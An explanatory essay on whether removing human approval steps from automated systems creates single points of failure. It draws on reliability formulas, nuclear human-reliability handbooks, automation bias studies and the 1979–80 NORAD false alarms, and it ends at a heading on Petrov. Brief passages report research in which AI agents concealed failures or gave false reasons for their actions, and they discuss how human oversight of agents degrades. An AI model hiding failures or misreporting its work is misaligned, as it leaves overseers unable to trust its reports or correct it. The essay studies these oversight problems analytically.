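# Does removing human checkpoints from automated decisions create new single points of failure?

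## Human checkpoints, single points of failure and how reliability is counted

A human checkpoint is a step in an automated process where a person must approve a machine's decision, can veto it, or is responsible for noticing and correcting its mistakes. Examples include a clerk releasing payments that a program has prepared, an officer authorising the firing of a missile, and a pilot watching the autopilot. Organisations remove these steps because people cost money and because waiting for them takes away much of the machine's speed.

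A single point of failure is one component, input or person whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Removing a human checkpoint sometimes creates a new one, as critics often object. In other cases the weak point was already there and the person's presence only hid it. Sometimes the person was the weak point, and removing them makes the system safer. The result depends on what the person was doing at the checkpoint and on which kind of failure is being counted.

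### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who require a person in an automated process rarely say what the person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, lists nine possible reasons, several of which have little to do with safety. A person may be there to preserve a job, to give reasons for a decision, or to show that somebody did something about the risk. Four of the nine relate to failure: catching errors, imposing delay, holding authority, and recovering the system afterwards.

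The most obvious function of a human checkpoint is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires (often to mailboxes nobody was checking), charged them, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and her co-authors cite, found an error rate of 93%. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. The gap suggests that reviewers removed many errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The high error rate among reviewed cases also suggests that review was not a reliable safeguard.

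Human checkpoints also slow decisions down, which can be useful even when the person is bad at spotting mistakes. For instance, regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a human to approve each trade. Even someone who approved every trade without reading it would slow the market down. A timer would do the same, so it could replace the person if delay were the only purpose.

A person with authority over a decision answers for it. Crootof and her co-authors think this is legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final call. A person who lacks them becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who is blamed for events they could not affect. In weapons systems, authority is often the main reason for keeping a person involved. Paul Scharre, a writer on military autonomy, divides the human role in an attack into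 essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe. He argues that automation could take over much of the operator's work and free people to concentrate on the other two.

Recovery begins after something has gone wrong, for example, when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive and the pilot pulls it out. The person who steps in need not have approved anything beforehand.

One person often does several of these jobs, and removing a checkpoint may end some of them and keep others. If a power company stops asking its engineers to countersign each switching order but keeps them in the control room, it loses the error-catching and delay that countersigning provided, but keeps most of the engineers' ability to help it recover from failures.

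### In, on and out of the loop

In the usual terms, a person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until the person approves. A person is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the person learns of the action only afterwards.

These labels are less informative than they seem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three traditions with different purposes: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the next model. They also argue that an overseer's presence does not guarantee oversight. People who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks largely by themselves) approve one request after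 another until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such arrangements fail, concludes that many of the failures are outside the control of the person whom the law then blames.

In the 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a component has failed as soon as it can no longer do its job, even if nobody needs it at that moment, and a backup's failure may go unnoticed until the backup is needed. By that standard, an approver who has stopped reading proposals has already failed, though nobody will find out until the first bad one arrives.

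### Series and parallel

In a 2018 handbook of safety definitions, NASA describes a single failure point as an independent element of a system, "hardware, software, or human", whose failure would mean the loss of objectives, hardware or crew. NASA also allows a human to be the protective device that stops a hazard from reaching its target. Since a person can be either a safeguard or a single point of failure, anyone who claims that removing a human checkpoint created a new single point of failure has to check whether the person removed was already one.

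Engineers measure this as reliability, R, the probability that a component or system does its job over a stated period. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), written for the Corps's own engineers, sets out the two basic formulas, which differ in how many components can fail without the system failing.

Components are in series when the system needs every one of them. Their reliabilities multiply:

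R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The idea goes back at least to the Second World War. A U.S. military handbook on the website of NAVSEA, the navy's ship-engineering command, credits the team behind the German V-1 missile with what was probably the first reliability model, a product rule sometimes called Lusser's law after Robert Lusser. Under this rule, a long chain of reliable parts can be unreliable as a whole. Course notes from Auburn University give the example of four units in series that each work 95% of the time. The system works 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.8145, of the time, so it fails nearly one time in five.

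Components are in parallel when the system works as long as at least one of them does. Now the chances of failure multiply:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

If the same four units run in parallel, the system fails only when all four fail together. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 160,000, so the system's reliability is 0.99999375. Every component in a series system is a single point of failure, while a working parallel system has none.

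### An approver is in series and in parallel

Where does an approver belong in this scheme? It depends on what one wants the system to do.

When the aim is to carry out an action, the machine and the human approver are in series because the action needs both. If the approver is asleep, overloaded or wrongly suspicious, the action doesn't happen, however well the machine works. This is a missed action, meaning the system fails to do something it should.

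If the aim is instead to stop a wrong action, the machine and the person are in parallel, because either can prevent it. The action happens only if the machine proposes it and the person lets it through.

The IAEA uses the word "coincidence" for a nuclear protection system that acts only when two or more channels signal together. A machine with a human approver has the same design, with a person as one of the channels. One faulty channel cannot set off such a system by itself, but if there are only two channels, one dead channel can keep it from acting when it should.

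Removing the approver thus reduces missed actions, because the approver is no longer a single point of failure for acting. It also increases wrong actions, and if no other barrier exists, the machine becomes a single point of failure for them.

In an invented example, a system proposes 10,000 actions a year, of which 10 are wrong and 9,990 are right. A reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and blocks 1% of the right ones.

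| In one year | With the reviewer | Without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions carried out | 2 | 10 |
| Right actions carried out | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Right actions blocked | about 100 | 0 |

The formulas give the same result. For stopping wrong actions, the parallel rule gives 1 − (0.001 × 0.2) = 0.9998 with the reviewer and 0.999 without. For letting right actions through, the reviewer is in series and multiplies reliability by 0.99. Removing the reviewer raises that factor to 1. The example leaves out actions that the machine should have proposed but didn't. An approver never sees those, so the checkpoint doesn't affect them.

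Removing the reviewer adds 8 wrong actions and lets through about 100 more good ones. Leaving aside salary and waiting time, the reviewer is worth having only if one wrong action does more than about 12.5 times as much harm as one missed action. Payments may easily meet this condition, since a customer whose payment the reviewer blocks can usually call and have it sent again, while money sent to a fraudster may be lost for good. The comparison is much harder in air defence, where firing at an airliner (a wrong action) and failing to fire at an incoming missile (a missed one) can each kill a great many people.

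The break-even point also rises as the machine improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but raises about as many false alarms. If only 1 proposal in 10,000 is wrong, the same reviewer, no less skilled, prevents 0.8 wrong actions a year and still blocks about 100 good ones. A wrong action then has to be about 125 times worse than blocking a good one to justify keeping the reviewer.

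A stricter reviewer would presumably catch more than 8 of the 10 wrong proposals but also block more than 100 of the good ones. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, a classifier that finds more of the cancerous lesions in a set of skin photographs will typically also mark more harmless ones as cancer.

### When two checks are worth only one

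The calculation above multiplied 0.001 by 0.2, which is sound if the reviewer misses 20% of this machine's wrong proposals. If the 80% catch rate came from somewhere else, such as a training exercise with assorted planted errors, using it here assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that one missing an error does not make the other more likely to miss it. The standard formulas also assume independence. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers states its series rule for "mutually independent" components, and NIST, the U.S. standards institute, sets the same condition for the series model in its engineering statistics handbook.

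A human reviewer's errors can easily be correlated with the machine's. The proposals the machine gets wrong may be the same ones that look right to a person, and the person often sees only what the machine shows them. The reviewer might then catch 80% of errors in general but only 10% of those that reach them. In the example, 9 wrong actions a year would get past the reviewer instead of 2, while the 100 good ones would still be blocked.

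A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate components fail. The IAEA's examples include design deficiencies, maintenance errors and the saturation of signals. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes in its definition that common causes make redundancy less effective. *Common cause failures*, a short teaching text from the University of Idaho, says the shared cause creates a single point of failure where the designer believed there was none. Three Mile Island had people in the loop in 1979, but an instrument misled them by showing an open valve as closed, which partly led them to take actions that uncovered the reactor core.

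The usual remedy is diversity, which means using different designs, data or methods for the same function so that they are less likely to fail together. NASA requires its space systems to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, and the choice between "similar or dissimilar redundancy" depends on the safety analysis. A second copy of a sensor protects against a broken wire but not against a flaw in the design that both copies share. Likewise, a person who reads the same display as the machine is less independent of it than people tend to assume.

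A bottleneck is the step with the least capacity, which limits how many cases the whole process can handle. If each review in the example took 15 minutes, 10,000 of them would take 2,500 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year, and the reviewer would soon hold up everything else. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest time in which a process can finish. Cutting a review saves time only if the review is on this path, so cutting one that runs while a lorry is loading saves none. When a review that everyone waits for is cut, another step becomes the slowest.

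### The claim as premises

With these terms in place, the claim that removing a human checkpoint creates a new single point of failure comes down to three premises:

1. The person at the checkpoint caught errors that mattered.
2. With the person gone, nothing else in the system catches them.
3. Those errors now pass through one component, whose failure alone is enough to cause the harm.

All three premises have to hold. If the reviewer was approving everything, premise 1 is false and the system already depended on the machine alone. Removing the checkpoint then exposes an existing single point of failure, and it may even help, because people will no longer rely on a safeguard that didn't work.

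Premise 2 is false if some other barrier catches the same errors that the person used to catch. This could be a hard limit on the size of a payment, a second program of different design, or a way of reversing the action before it does damage.

Premise 3 is the one people most often take for granted. If twenty sites each run decision software of their own design, removing the reviewers will let more errors out, which makes the sites less safe, but no single fault can bring down all twenty. If all twenty run the same model on the same data feed, one fault can. Both cases remove the same number of reviewers, but only the second creates a new single point of failure for the group.

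The premises cover only error-catching. Delay, authority and recovery need to be counted separately, because a checkpoint that fails the test in premise 1 can still serve one of these other functions. For example, if a reviewer has never caught a mistake but takes ten minutes to sign off, other people have those ten minutes to catch one.

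## How many errors a human check catches

The first premise is that the person was catching errors that mattered. An organisation can seldom tell from its own records whether this is true, because an error the reviewer missed looks just like a correct decision until it does damage. Engineers in chemical plants and nuclear power stations still have to estimate how many errors a human check catches.

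### An operator's credit in a chemical plant

Process-safety engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether a hazard has enough safeguards. They estimate how often an initial fault will occur, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as a safeguard. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a paper on the American Institute of Chemical Engineers website, defines one LOPA credit as a failure probability of 0.1, which means that an operator who earns one credit deals with nine alarms out of ten.

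Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and a relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years. Removing the operator makes accidents ten times as frequent, or one in 1,000 years, but the pump is still not a single point of failure because the relief valve remains.

To justify the 0.1, the analyst has to show that an operator in the control room can notice the alarm, decide what to do and do it in the time available. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, another paper on the institute's website, lists four properties of a valid layer: specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Training, nuisance alarms and floods of alarms all affect the operator's chance of failing. According to The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an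 Independent Protection Layer*, a trade article, the 0.1 holds only if the alarm's hardware is also independent, sharing no transmitter, network or input card with whatever caused the trouble.

Human checks can fail when a machine's warnings are unclear. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press a key to proceed. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so they kept doing it when the malfunction was real. Six patients received overdoses and three died. Dickerson concludes that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure".

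Operators in chemical plants can earn credit as a safeguard under the right conditions. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a process-safety conference paper, points out that a person, unlike an automatic shutdown, can recognise a false alarm and avoid stopping the plant unnecessarily.

Approving a machine's proposals is harder than answering an alarm, because nothing alerts the reviewer when a proposal is wrong. For such a reviewer, a miss rate of 0.1 is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one.

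### When an earlier failure makes the next one likelier

Nuclear engineers faced a related problem in estimating how often one operator catches another's mistake. The 1983 version of the standard source, Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, sets out five levels of dependence between two human actions. The formulas below give the probability that a check fails when the earlier step has failed, where q is the probability that the check fails on its own.

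| Dependence | Chance that the check fails too | If q = 0.01 | If q = 0.2 | If q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19q) / 20 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.050 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q) / 7 | 0.151 | 0.314 | 0.143 |
| High | (1 + q) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula mixes two cases. In one, the check shares the earlier failure completely, and in the other, it works as well as it would alone. At high dependence, the check shares the failure half the time, so its probability of failing is half of 1 plus half of q. At moderate dependence it shares the failure one time in seven, and at low dependence one time in twenty.

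The last column covers a reviewer who never makes a mistake when working alone. At high dependence, even this person misses half of the errors. Training can lower q, but below a certain point, catching more errors requires making the check less dependent on what it checks.

In the previous section's example, the reviewer misses 20% of wrong proposals, so 2 of the 10 wrong actions get through each year. If 20% is the miss rate when the reviewer works alone, and dependence on the machine is high, 6 get through. The reviewer then prevents 4 wrong actions instead of 8 and still blocks about 100 good ones. To justify the review, a wrong action has to do about 25 times as much harm as a blocked good one, up from 12.5.

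Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, apply the handbook to a control room crew dealing with a small leak of reactor coolant. One operator works the controls while a second directs a junior colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain judge that the second operator will mostly rely on the first to do his tasks correctly and will catch about half of his errors. They give a probability of 0.02 to one such error, forgetting to order a set of tasks elsewhere in the plant. An independent second operator who failed equally often would cut that to 0.0004, but one this dependent on the first cuts it only to about 0.01.

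These numbers look more exact than they are. Bell and Swain write that there are no "cut-and-dried rules" for choosing a level of dependence, and the analyst has to judge it by studying the work closely. Data on human error were scarce, so most of the handbook's basic error rates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. In 2021 the U.S. nuclear regulator, the NRC, issued a newer model in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation the next person faces. The old formulas are still useful for showing how quickly a second check loses value when it depends on the first.

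### A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary

Suppose a payment system shows its reviewer one line per payment, such as "supplier verified, amount matches invoice". If the system misread the invoice, the line repeats the mistake and even a careful reviewer cannot notice it. For errors of this kind, the human check fails whenever the system does. Other errors leave visible signs, such as an amount ten times larger than the supplier has ever charged, and the reviewer catches those at the usual rate.

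If half of the system's errors leave no trace in the summary, the reviewer misses (1 + q) / 2 of all errors, where q is the share of errors visible in the summary that the reviewer misses. This is the handbook's formula for high dependence. If nine in ten errors leave no trace and q is 0.2, the reviewer misses 92% of all errors. In a chemical plant, this reviewer would get no credit as a safeguard, because the warning would come through the same equipment that had failed.

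Summaries from AI agents may be especially unreliable evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

The missing evidence is often in the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically started less than a fifth of the way through, which left plenty of time for a summary to omit them.

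In a separate scan of 58 runs of one such system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26. In those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who saw only that answer would not know the work was unfinished.

Wang and colleagues studied machine agents rather than human reviewers, and they used a language model for the annotation. They looked only at failed runs, and successful runs may contain just as many observations that seem to contradict the answer. If so, a reviewer with the full record would raise many false alarms. Still, in most of the failed runs, a reviewer could have found such an observation in the full record, while a summary might have left it out.

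### People who have the evidence and follow the machine anyway

People do not always use the evidence available to them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid that was usually right and some without. Those with the aid missed more of the events that it failed to point out. Some also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments in front of them showed something else, so their decisions still depended on the machine even though they had independent information.

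The effect also depends on who is reviewing. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment in several countries in which members of the public tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were not military officers and their answers had no real consequences, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how many errors a trained crew would catch.

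In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) review recent studies and find that users often accept incorrect AI recommendations and that explanations from the AI do not reliably fix this. An explanation comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it can repeat the same error and make it more persuasive.

### Taking the human gates out of a research pipeline

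Removing reviewers and counting the errors that get through is a more direct way to find out what they catch. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) did this in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, using a pipeline of AI agents that choose a social-science question, analyse a dataset and write a paper. The full version had two safeguards. A researcher had to approve the question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and publication. Fixed, reproducible code handled the data and statistics (deterministic processing), whereas the unconstrained version let the language model write its own code.

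In the main experiment, 72 of 100 runs without either safeguard had a critical failure, such as invented references or conclusions that the results did not support. With both safeguards, 16 of 100 runs had one. This comparison can't show how much the people contributed, because both safeguards changed at once.

An 80-run ablation experiment removed parts of a system to see what each one does. It used two Chinese health surveys, with 20 runs in each condition, 10 per survey. Three experts graded the results without knowing which version of the system had produced each run.

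| Share of runs that failed | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| With deterministic processing | 0.20 (4 of 20) | 0.35 (7 of 20) |
| Without deterministic processing | 0.45 (9 of 20) | 0.70 (14 of 20) |

Taken at face value, the results mean that the human gates prevented about 43% of failures when the fixed code was in place and 36% when it was not. Both figures are well below the 90% that chemical plants assume an operator with a good alarm will prevent. Removing the fixed code did more harm than removing the human gates.

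Zhu and colleagues suggest that the safeguards may be complementary, because removing both adds 0.50 to the failure rate, more than the sum of the 0.15 and 0.25 from removing each alone. A simpler explanation fits the numbers at least as well: each safeguard backs up the other, so removing the gates adds only 0.15 when the fixed code is there but 0.25 when it isn't. If the gates alone let through 0.45/0.70 of the failures and the code alone lets through 0.35/0.70, two independent filters would leave a failure rate of about 0.23, compared with the 0.20 found in the experiment.

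There are too few runs to be confident in either reading, or even that the gates had an effect. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.48 for 4 failures against 7. If the gates made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up nearly half the time. Pooling the two rows gives 13 failures in 40 runs with gates and 21 in 40 without, for a p-value of about 0.11. This suggests the gates helped, but not strongly enough to be confident.

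The scoring also favours the gates. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when a researcher refused to publish a flawed study, since the gate had contained the error. That makes sense for measuring how many wrong papers get out, but it ignores missed actions, so a researcher who refused everything would have had a perfect score. In the main experiment, 35% of runs with both safeguards fell short on the cause-and-effect criterion, but only 16% counted as failures of any kind, presumably because the gates had stopped many of the others.

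One run suggests that a human check might work because the researcher has a warning from a source other than the language model. The AI system proposed comparing rural people covered by a new health insurance scheme with people in cities. The fixed code showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. The AI reviewers played this down in early drafts, but later rounds of review treated it as a serious defect, and the human researcher refused to publish.

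The experiment used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody measured how long the researchers spent at each gate or what they looked at. A social scientist deciding whether to publish has time to stop and think, so the results transfer poorly to an officer with seconds to decide or a clerk on the three-hundredth approval of the day.

### Whether review wears out, and whether it can be repaired

Mitchell and colleagues address the clerk's situation in their August 2026 paper on AI agents, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent usually has to supervise it too, but its plan, tool use and intermediate results appear faster than anyone can read them. Because the agent seldom needs correcting, the person gets little practice at correcting it and loses the skill and attention needed to deal with the rare serious error. A reviewer who caught most errors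 in the first week may therefore catch far fewer after a year.

Human approval can also create a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed plans, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve. The remaining errors will increasingly be ones that reviewers don't notice. In the handbook's terms, dependence would rise over time even if the reviewer's ability stayed the same.

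Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that using these tools takes the same attention that long sessions wear down.

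The position paper's evidence for a decline is suggestive. It includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The paper reports no new experiment and does not measure how a reviewer's catch rate changes over months of supervising an agent. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential".

Kasneci and Kasneci, writing a month earlier, describe much the same problem as "fictional human oversight" but treat it as an organisational failure. They argue that reviewers can exercise real judgment when the organisation gives them enough time, access to the original evidence and the authority to stop the system. They propose minimum review times for safety-critical decisions, a clear way to override the machine, and thresholds at which a release must stop. The proposal is reasoned but untested, and minimum review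 times would lose some of the speed gained by automating.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Mitchell and colleagues also think review can be improved. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and not benefit personally from an approval. It is unclear whether these measures keep working after months of routine approvals, when the agent is nearly always right.

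An organisation can test how many errors its own reviewers catch by planting known errors among the proposals, as both papers recommend. A high approval rate doesn't show this, because, as Kasneci and Kasneci note, it may mean either that the machine is good or that the review is a formality. The test doesn't need many errors. With 20, a reviewer who on average catches only half has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching 18 or more.

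Planted errors have to resemble the machine's own mistakes, and the reviewer has to see them on the usual screen. If a tester plants obvious typing errors in a system that mostly fails by misreading contracts, the test measures how well the reviewer works alone, and the reviewer may catch a far larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones.

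## What makes a human check independent: missile warning and air defence

Planted errors can show how many mistakes a reviewer catches, but not what the reviewer needs in order to catch them. Cold War missile warning and the 2003 invasion of Iraq provide a few well-documented cases in which a machine reported an attack that wasn't happening. In some of them people rejected the report. In others they acted on it, twice with fatal results. Four conditions may explain the difference:

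- Separate information: the person has evidence that did not pass through the machine.
- Time: the person can look at that evidence before having to act.
- Authority to refuse: the person may reject the machine's output without breaking the rules.
- A reason to doubt: something about the report, or about the system's history, suggests that it could be wrong.

Separate information is the easiest of these to quantify. The measure is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the attack is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the machine has failed. When the ratio is 1, the evidence can't help anyone decide. If a warning computer shows 200 incoming missiles, a second screen on the same computer will show 200 in either case, so its ratio is 1. Satellites with their own line to the command post might miss an attack this large only one time in a thousand, to use an invented figure.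 If they show nothing, the ratio is about 0.001, and the odds of a real attack fall a thousandfold.

### November 1979: test data on the live system

The American warning system used infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design. The sensors are diverse in the engineering sense, because a natural heat source that looks like a launch in satellite data need not show up on radar.

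Four command posts watched for an attack: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar, Pave Paws, sent their data straight to all four. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

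At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed hundreds of Soviet nuclear missiles on their way, according to UPI (2019). The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. All four command posts showed the same picture because they all displayed the output of NORAD's computers. Their agreement made a local glitch seem unlikely, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out, but it added no evidence that the attack was real.

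Sensor data revealed the error. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gives the official account for President Carter, most of it written by Harold Brown, the defense secretary. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than sixty seconds, and NORAD noticed some after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. Participants in an emergency conference call judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

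Six or eight minutes is short compared with the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, but a missile from a submarine off the coast could arrive much sooner. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints an account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, of what he heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski with news of some 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

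Gates published this second-hand account in 1996. Brown's report describes a much calmer morning, but he was reassuring the president and suggesting points to stress to the press. The sources also disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Odom and colleagues told Carter that none did. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert, and Forden, Podvig and Postol describe missile crews strapping themselves into their combat chairs in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Nobody disputes that fighters took off, or that the president's airborne command post took off without him.

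Newspapers reported that somebody had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request had failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the government paid $16 million for one.

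### June 1980: a faulty circuit

NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In June 1980 a circuit in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains that this was because data reached NORAD's own screen by another route, which avoided the faulty equipment. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the early-warning radars in the far north. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed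 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all listed as having already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers from one another. The numbers differed in June because the fault struck each line at random, whereas the screens in November had matched because they shared a source. If the circuit had sent the same false number to every post, the officers would have lost their third reason and perhaps part of the second, but they would still have known that the sensors had detected nothing.

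SAC and NORAD had separate information, but each had gaps. SAC had no direct line from the northern radars, so when its screen showed 2,020 missiles from that source, it could check the satellites itself but had to ask NORAD about the radars. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the others, so its officers could tell a caller that nothing was happening but could not have found the fault on their own screens. The telephone call let SAC and NORAD combine what they knew. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski told Carter that a secure telephone connection would stay open at all times from then on, so that staff could override false computer data sooner.

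Closing the incident took much longer than recognising the false alarm. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, long enough for an intercontinental missile launched at the start to have landed. The senators describe "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided the data were erroneous, and they ask whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Failing to respond to such an attack would be a missed action, and the record of false alarms contains no evidence about that kind of failure.

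The fault had also appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and it returned on 6 June. NORAD had installed software after 3 June to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not stop this one. SAC's display showed about 2,000 missiles, and NORAD's officers immediately reported that they had no confidence in the displays. The officers therefore also caught an error that the new automatic check had not stopped.

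### The decision the officers could not refuse

The warning set off military preparations even though the officers rejected it. Less than two minutes into the 3 June alert, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. It did the same on 6 June, even though everyone had learned three days earlier that this kind of display could be false.

SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, whether or not he believed the screen. Although an officer was present, the faulty circuit was already close to being a single point of failure for the order to start engines. It was not one for launching nuclear weapons, because that required further decisions from senior commanders and the president.

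The instruction made some sense because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, crews can switch the engines off again, and reacting late to a real attack would have been far worse than reacting to a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater defend the alert as prudent on these grounds.

The step still carried a risk. The National Security Archive reports that journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, starting a chain reaction. A defense official would not rule this out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

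Other people carried the error further. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off because a conference had begun, then took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles during the conference, which shows that human reports, like screens, can add false confirmation.

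After June, new rules required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. NORAD also got a display of its outgoing messages, and the line checks became ordinary test messages with no space for missile numbers. This last change did the most to remove the fault at its source, because a damaged test message could no longer look like an attack.

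### Practice at saying no

Deciding that a possible attack was not real was fairly routine. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and in the first half of 1980 they held 69. That is about one every four days, in addition to more than 3,700 routine conferences about other detections and changes to the sensors. Warning officers therefore got regular practice at rejecting a machine's output, which people supervising AI agents seldom get.

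The officers' record proves little, because none of the 147 detections was an attack. An officer who answered "no attack" every time without looking at the sensors would always have been right. People who face frequent false alarms can learn to check carefully or can stop believing the alarm, and nobody could tell which had happened until a real one came. Brown wrote to Carter that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing people to ignore a real one.

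Some alarms were harder to judge than those of November and June, because the sensor had detected something real. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that on 3 October 1979 one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands for troop training, and the possible flight paths of one included the United States. A second sensor could only have confirmed that launch, so the officers had to judge where the missile was going. GAO concluded that such alarms could happen again because no system can cover every exception.

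### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

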